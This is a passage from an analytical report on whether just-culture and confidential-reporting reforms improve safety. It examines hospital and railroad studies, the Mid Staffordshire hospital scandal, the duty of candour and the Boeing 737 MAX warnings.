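
Trusts that staff considered punitive received fewer reports, as Leape would have predicted. But the correlation was only −0.18, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in the trusts' rankings. Fair treatment, the measure closest to the idea of a just culture, was not significantly related to reporting.

Toffolutti and Stuckler (2019), in *A culture of openness is associated with lower mortality rates*, used the same mortality ratio to study 137 English trusts from 2012 to 2014, with a more encouraging result. They built an openness score from the staff survey. After adjusting for the trusts' operating capacity, they found that each additional point of openness was associated with 6.48 percent lower mortality. This is compatible with the other study's result, because that study measured how many reports staff sent rather than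 what they thought of their employer.

Toffolutti and Stuckler's data can't establish their claim that openness "has improved health care quality". A well-run hospital may have both candid staff and fewer deaths because it has good managers and enough nurses. Staff may also rate their hospital more highly when they see patients doing well. The openness score also covers more than freedom from blame. In *When Doctors and Nurses Can Disclose and Discuss Errors*, an article from the researchers' university, Todesco reported a correlation of 0.84 between the score and the share of staff who said their trust took action after errors.

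The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Todesco reports that the average openness score rose from 13.63 in 2012 to 16.49 in 2014. If each point cut mortality by 6.48 percent, and the scores are on the same scale, that rise alone would have reduced hospital deaths by about 17 percent in two years, which would have been hard to miss.

### Mersey Care and other restorative programs

The Social Partnership Forum's *Creating a just and learning culture* (2025), a guide for NHS employers and unions, presents Mersey Care's restorative just culture as a case study. The trust has developed online courses on the approach.

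The best-known evaluation, by Kaur and colleagues (2019), linked the program to fewer suspensions and dismissals, more reports of adverse events and lower staff costs. Kaur's co-authors included Sidney Dekker, who had developed the approach, and the trust's chief executive and workforce director, all of whom had a stake in the program's success. The evaluation compared a single trust before and after the change, so other events at the trust could account for some of the results. The fall in suspensions shows mainly that managers followed the new policy. None of the results shows whether patients came to less harm.

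Turner and colleagues studied another restorative program in health care, which involved patients' families in reviewing incidents. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 systematic review, summarizes their results. Before the program, 78 percent of reviews produced recommendations, with an average of 1.9 per incident. Afterwards, all 19 reviews did, and the average rose to 3.9. This increase is better evidence of learning than a rise in reports would be, but hospitals don't always carry out recommendations, and the additional ones may be minor.

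Some organizations abandon the approach even when it seems to be working. *Scoping Review of Restorative Justice in Academics and Medicine* describes a company that stopped despite good results because managers who were used to making decisions in private found the openness too risky.

### A stronger test on the railroads

A 1908 law gives American railroads and their workers a financial reason to blame each other after an accident. To get compensation, injured workers have to prove that the railroad was negligent, and they receive less if they were partly at fault.

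The Federal Railroad Administration tried to avoid this problem with its Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). Workers send reports to an outside body, now NASA, which removes their names. A team of workers, managers and federal inspectors looks for causes and recommends changes. Workers who report are protected from discipline for many minor violations, even some that management already knows about.

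Ranney, Davey and colleagues (2019), in *Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) Lessons Learned Evaluation*, followed the first four sites, two freight railroads and two passenger railroads, for five years each. The evaluators could measure harm by derailments, a big advantage over hospital studies because a derailed train is much harder to hide than a wrong dose. If workers became more candid and reported more minor derailments, the program would look worse.

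| Site | Measure | Before the program or during low use | During the program or high use | Change | Change at comparison site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Derailments due to human factors, per 100,000 cars moved | 4.85 | 2.87 | −41% | +9% (not significant) |
| 2 | Derailments caused by damaged switches, per month | 0.80 | 0.56 | −30% | No comparison site |
| 2 | Injuries in the transportation department, per month | 9.29 | 7.60 | −18% | No comparison site |
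| 3 | Yard derailments, per month | 3.2 | 2.6 | −20% (not significant) | No comparison site |
| 4 | All derailments, per year | 22 | 15 | −32% | −40% |

Site 1 provides the best evidence. The comparison site belonged to the same railroad, had the same senior manager, and had similar staff numbers and traffic. Workers at Site 1 had submitted many reports about derailments, and the railroad had responded with measures such as a yard camera and reflective markers that made it easier to see how switches were set. However, Site 1 started with more than twice the derailment rate of the comparison site. If the years before the program had been unusually bad, some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

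At Site 4, derailments due to human factors fell by 41 percent, the same as at Site 1. But they also fell by 39 percent in parts of the same railroad without C3RS, so the evaluators concluded that the program had made no difference. Sites 2 and 3 had no comparison site, so their improvements could also reflect a wider trend. Site 3 was also running another safety program at the same time.

Site 2 offers a plausible explanation of how immunity could prevent accidents. A train that runs through a switch set the wrong way can damage the switch. Crews who feared discipline sometimes tried to repair the damage themselves without telling anyone, and the next train could then derail. Once they had protection, they told their managers, who had the switch fixed immediately. Such a report could prevent an accident without any analysis or new policy.

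The figures for Site 2 only weakly support this explanation. The evaluators counted a month as high use if workers reported at least one damaged switch. Derailments seemed to return to their old level in months without such a report, but the program had only seven such months. At the average rates in the table, the difference over seven months is fewer than two derailments. Injuries rose again during a longer gap of over a year, when many members of the review team left at once and work on preventing injuries slowed. However, members of the team had helped the evaluators decide which of their own measures might have affected injuries, and injury rates did not improve at Sites 3 or 4.

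The evaluators also chose different measures for each site, partly based on what staff said had improved. This makes sense if the sites were working on different hazards, but it increases the chance of finding an improvement by luck. Speeding was the most common subject of reports, and the evaluators found no reliable way to measure whether it had decreased.

### More reports and no fewer derailments

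Site 4 received more than three times as many reports per eligible worker as any other site. Yet it took few corrective measures, the program had no measurable effect on derailments there, and the site left when the trial ended. Ranney and colleagues found that some workers at the site were more interested in avoiding discipline than in explaining what had gone wrong. Workers also had reason to distrust the program, because management disciplined one of them for an offense related to a report, and that worker lost six months of work. The share of workers willing to report fell from 82 to 62 percent at Site 4, while it rose from about half to 83 percent at Sites 1 and 2.

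Better attitudes did not guarantee fewer accidents either. Workers at all four sites, including Site 4, came to see their supervisors as fairer. At Site 3, discipline hearings fell by 39 percent, which saved an estimated $890,000. The railroad and its workers benefited, but a program that protects people from discipline should reduce hearings whether or not it makes trains safer.

Since the first trials, the program has spread mostly among passenger railroads. By August 2022 it had 23 members, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System* (Multer, Safar and colleagues, 2024) compared members with other railroads. Members had lower accident rates in some cases, but not consistently over time, and the comparison did not account for other differences between the railroads.

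Multer and colleagues also classified 232 changes that railroads had made in response to reports. Only 15.5 percent were engineering changes, such as new equipment or physical barriers. Another 43.5 percent were administrative, such as training or revised procedures, and 27.2 percent were symbolic, such as signs. Nearly a fifth of all changes were written communications, like the memo about the morphine pumps. Most railroads did not formally track whether their changes worked. The railroads supplied the list themselves and may have left out some changes.

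The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers how one of the largest railroads set up its program, not whether accidents fell.

### How strong the evidence is for each outcome

The evidence is strongest for an effect on reporting. Reports fell by half when Denmark removed confidentiality and rose when NASA took over from the FAA. The studies of English hospitals and American railroads suggest that encouragement and feedback also matter, so it's unclear how much of an increase comes from protection alone.

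The evidence on attitudes is mixed. Railroad workers came to trust their supervisors more, but Edwards found little improvement in American hospitals. Surveys also make it easy to find some success. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents* finds that, in programs that support staff after an incident, awareness and satisfaction improved more consistently than verifiable clinical or workforce outcomes.

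There is decent evidence that organizations make changes in response to reports, since the railroads could list the changes they had made. But few studies count the changes an organization would have made anyway, and fewer test whether the changes worked. The largest review of just-culture programs covered 36 interventions from literature published between 2000 and 2024. Many were existing safety measures that hospitals had adapted for the purpose, and the reviewers found it hard to tell which activities had led to success.

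The evidence is weakest on whether the reforms reduced harm. Site 1 is the only railroad site with both a clear improvement and a comparison site that did not improve. The hospital studies show correlations at best. According to *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, the NHS had collected over 4 million reports, more than three times as many as NASA's system had received since 1976, but long-term studies had not shown that care had become safer.

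Reviews have found for years that few studies test whether safety programs work. Dückers, Faber and Cruijsberg (2009), in *Safety and risk management interventions in hospitals*, noted that most studies only described programs, and that journals tend to publish positive results. Murray, Lee and Larson (2023), in *Requirements for implementing a 'just culture' within healthcare organisations*, reviewed 16 articles and identified leadership, training, accountability and open communication as essential to a just culture. According to *Restorative Just Culture*, a study of what such programs need to succeed, the 2023 review also concluded that most writing on just culture was theoretical. McKay, Innes and Hope (2025), in *Just culture in healthcare settings*, found 23 empirical studies to review, so researchers are at least collecting more data.

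### A trial that could settle the question of harm

Researchers could test whether a just culture reduces harm by introducing it at different hospitals at different times, in an order decided by lottery. The lottery would make it unlikely that the best-run hospitals all started first. Hospitals still waiting would be the comparison group. The veterans' hospitals staggered their reforms in a similar way, with 18 starting in 2019, 67 in 2021 and 54 in 2022.

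The trial would need a count of harm that doesn't depend on reports. Reviewers could examine a random sample of patients' records, as the American inspectors did, without knowing which hospitals had started the program. If 5 percent of patients suffered preventable harm and the program cut this to 4 percent, a simple comparison of two groups would require about 6,700 records from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is about 13,400 records in total, or nearly 100 from each of 139 hospitals. Researchers would need more than this because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes.

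If staff become more candid, harm measured from patients' records could appear to rise, because staff may describe their errors more fully in the notes. The researchers should therefore also count events that leave evidence whatever staff write, such as deaths, laboratory-confirmed infections and repeat operations. They should choose these measures before the trial starts, so that they can't pick whichever ones happen to improve.

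Researchers would also have to check whether managers changed their behavior. Disciplinary records and confidential interviews could show whether a hospital had stopped suspending nurses for honest errors or had only announced that it would.

A larger version of the trial could separate the effects of immunity and feedback. Some hospitals would give immunity to staff who report errors, some would promise a prompt response to every report, some would do both, and the rest would carry on as before. If harm fell only at hospitals that did both, immunity alone would not be enough. If harm fell as much at hospitals that only improved feedback as at those that did both, supporters would have to justify immunity by its fairness to staff instead of its effect on safety.

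## Mid Staffordshire: warnings raised, withheld and ignored

Between 2005 and 2009, some staff at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands kept quiet because they were afraid, while others spoke up and found that nobody acted. Managers also passed good news upward and withheld bad news. Protecting people who reported could have fixed only part of the problem.

The Healthcare Commission, which then inspected hospitals in England, published its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* in 2009. It found receptionists with no clinical training assessing emergency patients because there were too few nurses. Some nurses were looking after patients on heart monitors they had not been trained to read. Relatives described patients lying for hours in soiled sheets. In 2006/07 the trust that ran the hospital had set out to save £10 million, about 8 percent of its turnover, and had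 cut more than 150 posts. It was also trying to become a foundation trust, which would give it more independence from government.

Robert Francis, a barrister, then led two inquiries. His 2010 report described patients' experiences, and the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) examined why the many bodies overseeing the hospital had not stepped in. Francis concluded that the truth had come out partly through mortality statistics, but mainly because a group of patients and relatives kept complaining.

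### The disputed number of deaths

The commission's summary does not give a number of deaths, but many accounts say that between 400 and 1,200 people died because of poor care. In 2009 the law firm Irwin Mitchell attributed this range to the commission's report and described it as the number of deaths above what would have been expected. The Birmingham Post later wrote that poor care had caused 400 deaths, but better care would not necessarily have prevented every death above the expected total.

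The summary instead gives a mortality ratio like the one Howell and colleagues used, in which 100 means as many deaths as expected. For adults admitted as emergencies, Mid Staffordshire's ratio was between 127 and 145 over three years.

The expected number of deaths depends on how fully a hospital records its patients' illnesses. Suppose 1,300 patients die at a hospital where the expected number, based on its records, is 1,000. The ratio is 130, and there are 300 excess deaths. If the hospital failed to record some serious illnesses and the expected number should have been 1,200, the correct ratio is 108 and there are 100 excess deaths.

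The trust favored this kind of explanation and put much of its effort into checking its records instead of its care. One senior doctor told Francis that an outside firm's analysis had reassured them, but no report to that effect had ever existed. When the commission read the notes of 30 patients who had died, it found fault with the treatment or monitoring of many of them. The ratio was also high for conditions as different as heart disease and infections. Poor care therefore probably caused some deaths, but Francis warned in 2010 that calculating their number from the ratios would be misleading.

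### Helene Donnelly's complaints

Helene Donnelly was a nurse in Stafford's emergency department, where a national target limited waits to four hours. A senior nurse whose shift missed the target too often had to explain why at a meeting the next morning. Donnelly said that staff falsified waiting times to avoid these meetings. She admitted going along with it when a patient had already been treated and was only 5 or 10 minutes over, but she refused when patients were 20 or 30 minutes over and nobody had seen them.

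According to BBC News' *Stafford Hospital nurse gets 'direct line' for whistleblowers*, the nurse filled in numerous incident forms and saw no sign that anyone had read them. She told Francis that she didn't take the matter further because she was afraid and thought nobody wanted to know.

On October 28, 2007, Donnelly complained in writing that senior staff had asked her to lie about waiting times. A month later she complained again, about threats from colleagues of the nurses she had named. People told her to watch her back and said they knew where she lived. Another nurse followed her into the staff toilet, locked the door and demanded to know whether Donnelly was going to say anything about her. After late shifts, Donnelly had her husband or a parent collect her because she was afraid to walk to her car.

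The trust initially moved the senior nurses out of the department and appointed an outside investigator, who heard from three other complainants. But managers left obvious interview invitations in nurses' pigeonholes, and witnesses had to leave their shifts in front of colleagues. The investigation stopped without a formal decision on whether Donnelly was right. The senior nurses apparently received low-level warnings and returned to the department. Donnelly left in 2008, and former colleagues later told her that her experience had deterred them from speaking up. The nursing regulator eventually struck off two nurses after hearing evidence from her and others.

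Donnelly had altered records herself, so complaining about the practice meant reporting herself, and her employer's promise not to discipline her might have made it easier to come forward sooner. But it would not have stopped her colleagues from threatening her. She needed managers to keep her name confidential, deal with the people threatening her and finish the investigation.

### Doctors who kept quiet

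Francis found that hardly any doctors took their concerns outside the trust before the commission began investigating. Pradip Singh, a consultant in digestive diseases, had written to managers about staffing and about a surgeon's performance. When asked why he had not gone further, he said, "I might make a mistake and that could be the end of my career". He expected managers to use an unrelated error against him later. Protecting him from punishment for raising concerns would not have removed that fear, but a hospital that treated all honest errors fairly might have.

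Another consultant, Verghese Cheeran David, said he had taken "the path of least resistance" as he neared retirement. He described veiled threats that speaking up could cost him discretionary pay awards. A rule against punishing staff who speak up is hard to apply to such awards, because managers can withhold them without saying why.

A 1998 law already protected whistleblowers from retaliation by their employers, and the trust's own policies promised support and confidentiality, but Francis thought the law would not reassure people who had to face angry colleagues. Some of the fear of speaking up may have been exaggerated. Dr. Turner, a trainee in the emergency department with more to lose than most consultants, complained to a supervisor and to his professional college, and telephoned the Healthcare Commission three times before anyone responded. He suffered no reprisals and became a consultant.

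These cases can't show how often staff kept quiet out of fear. Inquiries hear mainly from people who spoke up or who are willing to explain why they didn't, and a nurse who is still afraid is unlikely to volunteer as a witness.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Managers received some of the most serious warnings, so better protection would have made little difference to those. In 2005 two nurses complained about care on a ward for injured patients. Robina Barry, a psychologist from another trust, investigated and found that the complaints were more than justified. In just over a year the ward had sent in 2 of the 53 pressure-sore returns it was due to submit, and nobody had acted on the missing ones. Staff who filed incident reports rarely heard back.

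The trust's acting chief executive and its chair saw Barry's report. The chair considered the problems "operational" and left them to the executives, and the board never discussed them. Barry received a note of thanks and heard nothing more. She later wrote that the trust had suspended the nurses who complained, and that they were so traumatized that they left. Immunity might have spared them suspension, but the board would still not have discussed their warning.

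A consultant physician, Dr. Daggett, wrote to managers between 2001 and 2008 about shortages of doctors and nurses and the standard of emergency care. Most managers replied courteously and defended the trust. He said that consultants eventually "lost heart". Dekker and Laursen's operators might have done the same if nobody had used their reports.

The formal reporting system could fail even when staff used it. Gillian Astbury, a patient with diabetes, died on April 11, 2007, after nurses failed to give her insulin. Within days the trust filed a report on the national system, noting that nobody had signed for her insulin on the morning before she died. The regional health authority flagged the case as serious and emailed its director of nursing a link to the report, which he did not open. The following month he received a list of 110 flagged cases.

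The trust's solicitor investigated and found that the nursing records were almost nonexistent, that the ward sometimes had only one qualified nurse, and that "similar issues are occurring regularly". The authority closed the case in March 2010, six months before it received his findings.

More reports could have made this worse. If the authority could properly investigate only 20 of its 110 flagged cases, each had about an 18 percent chance of being properly investigated. Persuading frightened staff to report another 110 would have cut that to 9 percent, unless the authority also hired more people or got better at choosing which reports to read.

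### Good news for the board

Patients complained that nobody answered their call bells, fed them or changed their beds. The board saw these complaints only as totals under headings such as "communication" and "quality of care". Its chair did not read individual complaints and told Francis that they could give a biased view. In a 2006 survey, 47 percent of staff said they would not want to be treated at their own hospital, but the minutes of a meeting between managers and unions recorded only the positive results.

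The trust also withheld an expert's opinion from a coroner. In April 2006 a junior doctor sent home John Moore-Robinson, a young man who had fallen off his mountain bike. Moore-Robinson died the next day of a ruptured spleen. Ivan Phair, the senior emergency consultant, wrote in a report for the coroner that better assessment might have prevented the death. The trust's lawyer asked him to remove this, saying she wished to avoid "stressing possible failures on the part of the Trust". Phair refused at first and then shortened the report, but the trust did not send the coroner either version. The family learned of the report only during Francis's first inquiry. The coroner later said he would probably have called Phair as a witness, but doubted that his own conclusions would have changed.

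Phair had been candid and nobody had punished him for it, so he did not need immunity. The obstacle was that someone else controlled where his report went. A direct route to the coroner, like the one that lets pilots report to NASA without going through their employers, would have helped more.

In one sense, though, the trust was itself a reporter with a reason to stay silent, because it had to declare each year whether it met national standards, and admitting a failure would bring extra scrutiny. Trudi Williams, its head of governance, said that if managers thought they were compliant, "we would be looking for the evidence that said we were compliant". Regulators could offer trusts a smaller penalty for self-reporting, as Kaplow and Shavell suggest, but that relies on inspectors finding hidden failures, and at Stafford they took years to find them.

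Regulators did not always tell each other what they knew. On January 28, 2008, the Healthcare Commission wrote to the trust that it might open a formal investigation, and copied in the regional authority. Four days later the trust became a foundation trust. Monitor, the regulator that approved the change, did not know about the letter. Its chair said Monitor would have halted the application if it had known.

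### Candour and speak-up guardians

Francis recommended that hospitals encourage and insist on reporting, and that staff learn what happened to their reports. He also wanted a legal duty to tell patients when treatment might have caused serious harm. The government introduced a *duty of candour* for NHS trusts in November 2014. When an incident causes at least moderate harm, the trust must tell the patient or family, apologize, and explain in writing what it has found.

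The duty of candour has weak penalties. The first prosecution came in 2020, when a court fined the hospital trust in Plymouth £1,600 and ordered it to pay about £11,000 more in costs and charges. Mid Staffordshire had agreed to pay Moore-Robinson's family £15,000. Suppose admitting an error would lead to a claim of that size, while hiding it would carry a 10 percent chance of having to pay both the claim and a penalty like Plymouth's. Hiding the error would cost about £2,800 on average, compared with £15,000 for admitting it, so a trust that considered only money would say nothing. Reputation and conscience matter too, and AvMA argues that honesty reduces claims. The small number of prosecutions doesn't show that trusts comply, because nobody has a full count of the incidents they should disclose. A trust also can't tell a family about an error that its own staff have hidden from it.

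After a further review by Francis in 2015, every NHS trust had to appoint a *Freedom to Speak Up guardian*, with whom staff can raise concerns in confidence. Guardians pass these concerns on to managers and can go to the board or a regulator if nothing happens. They are therefore meant to help both when staff are afraid to speak up and when managers ignore warnings.

Guardians recorded about 7,000 cases in 2017/18 and 32,000 in 2023/24, though more organizations had guardians by then. Donnelly (2024), who had helped create the role and worked as a guardian, told a later public inquiry in *Witness Statement of Helene Donnelly* that guardians had raised awareness and support, but that trusts had appointed some unsuitable people. Guardians are on the payroll of the trusts they may have to challenge, and the national office that trains them has no legal power to enforce its advice. In 2025 the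 government announced plans to close that office while keeping guardians in hospitals. Donnelly wanted the focus to shift from encouraging staff to speak up to how leaders respond. Senior managers had told her they still brought boards only good news.

The latest NHS staff survey, from 2025, fits her view, since staff were more likely to feel secure raising concerns than to expect their organization to act. Donnelly (2025), in *Second Witness Statement of Helene Donnelly*, calls this survey probably the most objective way to see which trusts have an open culture. But it can't show how much guardians have achieved, because every trust had to have one and there is no comparison group. A survey also protects patients only if somebody acts on it, and Mid Staffordshire's own surveys had shown warning signs for years.

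### What to punish

Francis and Don Berwick, an American doctor who advised the government after the inquiry, both wanted to avoid punishing honest mistakes but differed over criminal law. Francis proposed making it a crime for doctors, nurses or directors to deliberately mislead patients about serious harm, to lie to a regulator, or to obstruct others in their duty of candour. Berwick's 2013 review recommended that the NHS abandon blame as a tool and described fear as toxic to safety. It said criminal sanctions should be extremely rare and mainly deter willful or reckless neglect or mistreatment. It also opposed an automatic duty to tell patients about every error and near miss, on the grounds that this would produce defensive paperwork.

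The government adopted parts of each. It placed the duty of candour on organizations instead of individual staff, and made it an offense for care providers to supply certain false or misleading information. In 2015 Parliament also made willful neglect by health workers a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison.

A penalty for concealment does little to deter a nurse who was alone with the patient from hiding an error. Managers are easier to catch because they leave letters, emails and minutes, as the trust's lawyers did in the Moore-Robinson case. The case for criminal penalties is therefore stronger for managers who suppress reports than for nurses who hide errors. But managers might respond by putting less in writing, or by not asking questions or reading complaints, so that they have nothing to conceal.

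RCNi's *Staff bullying* reports that Donnelly called on MPs to impose greater sanctions on people who bully and intimidate staff. Such sanctions would give reporters protection from their colleagues, which immunity can't provide.

### The Hillsborough Law

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, would go further than the duty of candour. The name refers to a crush at Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield in 1989 that killed 97 Liverpool fans. An independent panel found in 2012 that police had covered up their own mistakes and blamed the fans. As introduced in September 2025, the bill required public bodies and officials to be candid with inquiries, inquests and similar investigations. Those who intentionally or recklessly broke the duty could go to prison for up to two years. The bill also created an offence of misleading the public.

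The House of Commons passed the bill unanimously on July 14, 2026, after a long dispute over the intelligence services. *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies* (Lawless, 2026) reports that the government agreed to include the services, with a secure process for information that could affect national security. Lawless expected the House of Lords to approve the bill within weeks, but in early December it was still not law. ExecProsec's campaign text *Include all lawmakers under the Hillsborough Law* objects that the bill would make it a crime for ministers, police, nurses and civil servants to lie to the public, but not for members of Parliament. It lists a vote on the issue for December 7.

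Such a law would probably have forced the Stafford trust to give Phair's report to the coroner. It would have done less for Gillian Astbury, because the duty applies once an investigation is under way, and the failures on her ward went uncorrected before she died.

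## Boeing 737 MAX: warnings inside the company

Several Boeing employees raised concerns about the 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed, most of them openly, in emails and meetings. As at Mid Staffordshire, the people who received the warnings often failed to act on them. Some Boeing staff feared punishment, but pressure over cost and schedule and the deliberate withholding of information from the FAA explain more of what went wrong.

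The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically when a sensor indicated that the plane was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS more than 20 times, and the plane dived into the Java Sea. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another false reading set off MCAS. The crashes killed all 346 people aboard the two planes.

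The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same plane. They regained control by cutting electrical power to the system MCAS was moving. The captain recorded several warning messages in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power, so the next crew did not know what had worked. Similarly, in 1974 a United crew survived a hazard on approach to Dulles that a later crew did not hear about.

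The fullest account of the earlier warnings is the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. Republicans on the committee called it partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but the staff based much of it on Boeing's own emails.

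### Engineers' questions about MCAS

Boeing engineers identified the main dangers of MCAS years before the crashes:

| Date | Who asked whom | Question | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | An engineer asked two test pilots | One pilot had taken over 10 seconds to react in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Should Boeing rate the hazard more severely? | Boeing used a rating that did not require a second sensor |
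| December 2015 | An engineer asked colleagues | Could the failure of a single sensor affect MCAS? | Boeing delivered the plane with MCAS relying on one sensor |
| June 15, 2016 | The same engineer asked colleagues | What would happen if the sensor data were faulty? | A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately |
| June 16, 2016 | Another engineer asked a colleague | Was it a safety issue that MCAS could activate repeatedly? | The colleague did not think so |

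The questions in June 2016 followed a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot. Participants in a June 22 meeting decided that faulty sensor data did not require a redesign, because other systems would also react to the failure. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques.

The committee's account does not suggest that anyone threatened these engineers. They had asked the right questions, so a promise of immunity would not have helped. The answers they got were wrong, and they needed someone without a stake in the existing design to check them.

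The answers also did not reach everyone who needed them. In March 2016 Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's horizontal stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the change. He told the committee that he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond.

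The engineer who asked about the single sensor could also have gone to the FAA, as an *authorized representative*, one of the Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. The committee found that the engineer did not pass on the concerns from 2016 to the agency. The engineer may have been afraid to, or may have accepted what colleagues said.

### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

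Gates, Miletich and Kamb reported in the Seattle Times that Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who studied past crashes to make new planes safer, filed an internal ethics complaint seven weeks after the second MAX crash. He alleged that managers had blocked safety improvements to keep costs down, including *synthetic airspeed*. This system estimates a plane's speed from other data and can help reveal a faulty sensor. Boeing's 787 already had it. According to CNN (2019), Ewbank alleged that a chief test pilot and other engineers had also wanted to study it for the MAX.

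According to the complaint, engineers raised the idea of adding synthetic airspeed with managers three times, and Teal made the final decision to leave it out because of cost and the possible effect on pilot training. In a 2013 email that supports the claim about training, a Boeing technical pilot warned that making synthetic airspeed standard would probably jeopardize the goal of letting 737 pilots switch to the MAX without simulator training.

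If the FAA had required simulator training, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing $200 million to nearly $400 million on sales to Southwest alone.

AirInsight's *Insight Monday 22 June 2020* (2020) says that Ewbank resigned in 2015 after Boeing dismissed his concerns, and rejoined in 2018. In his complaint he wrote that his fear of retaliation was high "despite all official assurances". Boeing told CNN that it had several channels for complaints and protected the confidentiality of people who used them. Fear may have delayed Ewbank's formal complaint, but managers still heard the proposal.

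In June 2020 Ewbank made his case in a letter to the Senate. Gates reported in *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* that Ewbank wanted further changes before the MAX flew again. The Senate Commerce Committee later included the letter as an appendix to its *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report*.

It's uncertain whether synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash. The House committee thought it might have given the Lion Air crew another clue to the faulty sensor. But the Ethiopian pilots diagnosed the problem correctly without it and still could not save the plane.

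### Ed Pierson's letters about the factory

On June 9, 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing built the MAX, emailed a warning to Scott Campbell, the general manager of the 737 program. Pierson wrote that the workforce was exhausted, that schedule pressure was leading people to bypass established processes, and that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside. He recommended pausing the production line so workers could catch up.

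Campbell replied the next morning that quality came before schedule, but he and Pierson did not meet until July 18. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, Campbell answered, "The military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing continued with its plan to increase production from 47 planes a month to 52. Pierson retired early in August, unhappy with the response.

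After the Lion Air crash he took his concerns higher:

- In December 2018 he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. A company lawyer telephoned him in January, and Pierson sent the lawyers a detailed list of problems.
- On February 19, 2019, he wrote to every member of the board and asked them to inform accident investigators and the FAA. He got no reply. The second plane crashed less than three weeks later.
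- He and his lawyers then sent three letters each to the FAA and the NTSB, and one to the transportation secretary. The FAA interviewed him only after members of Congress demanded it at a hearing in December 2019.

Everyone who could have stopped the production line knew about Pierson's concerns or could have found out. In September 2018 the Seattle Times reported that managers had ruled out a pause because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the company's stock price. Muilenburg later told Congress that Boeing had added quality checks in response to Pierson's concerns but confirmed that it had not reduced the production rate.

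The House committee found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. His letters are therefore good evidence of how Boeing handled a warning, but they do not show that heeding it would have prevented either crash.

### The 2016 survey

The FAA depends on authorized representatives because, as Stars and Stripes (2021) reports, it does not have enough staff to review new Boeing planes fully by itself. In November 2016, while the FAA was deciding whether to certify the MAX, Boeing surveyed the staff who did this work. More than 520 responded:

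| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Had experienced what they saw as undue pressure | 39% |
| Of those, had experienced it more than once | 80% |
| Worried about the consequences of reporting undue pressure | 29% |
| Understood how to report it | 97% |

Roughly 200 people had therefore felt undue pressure, and about 150 worried about reporting it. Muilenburg emphasized the 97 percent figure in his testimony, but knowing how to file a report does not make it safe to file one. Protecting people who reported pressure would also not have removed its causes, which respondents said were heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to Boeing and the FAA.

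The survey does not show how often pressure led anyone to approve an unsafe design. The most frightened staff, whom the survey was meant to find out about, may also have been reluctant to answer. Stars and Stripes reported that two senior Boeing officials dismissed the findings in interviews with congressional staff. Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019) reports that Congress had received the results from an individual, not in the documents Boeing formally handed over.

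In a 2019 survey, 44 percent of these engineers reported undue pressure, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. Pressure may have grown, or the crashes may have made people more willing to report it. In a later survey, 49 percent thought interference had eased, 45 percent saw no change and 6 percent thought it was worse.

The FAA had similar problems among its own staff. In a draft survey from 2020, 34 percent of respondents named fear of retribution as one reason employees did not report safety issues, and 49 percent believed that safety concerns would not be addressed.

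### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

Some information stayed inside Boeing because disclosing it could have been costly. At a meeting in June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as new might lead to "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

On March 30, 2016, hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove all mention of the system from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Boeing says it told the FAA about the wider operating range many times and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests.

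Boeing also kept quiet about the pilot who had taken more than 10 seconds to respond. Six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 mentioned the result, and at least four authorized representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it was not required to share these documents.

In August 2017 Boeing also found that a cockpit alert meant to tell pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. An authorized representative agreed to let Boeing postpone the repair until 2020. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault.

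The representatives were a weak channel to the regulator because Boeing paid them and could affect their careers, a problem that pilots who report to NASA do not have.

### What a just culture could have changed

A just culture deals mainly with fear. It could have reassured the 29 percent who worried about reporting undue pressure, and perhaps encouraged Ewbank to complain sooner. It would also have protected a mechanic who admitted a mistake caused by fatigue.

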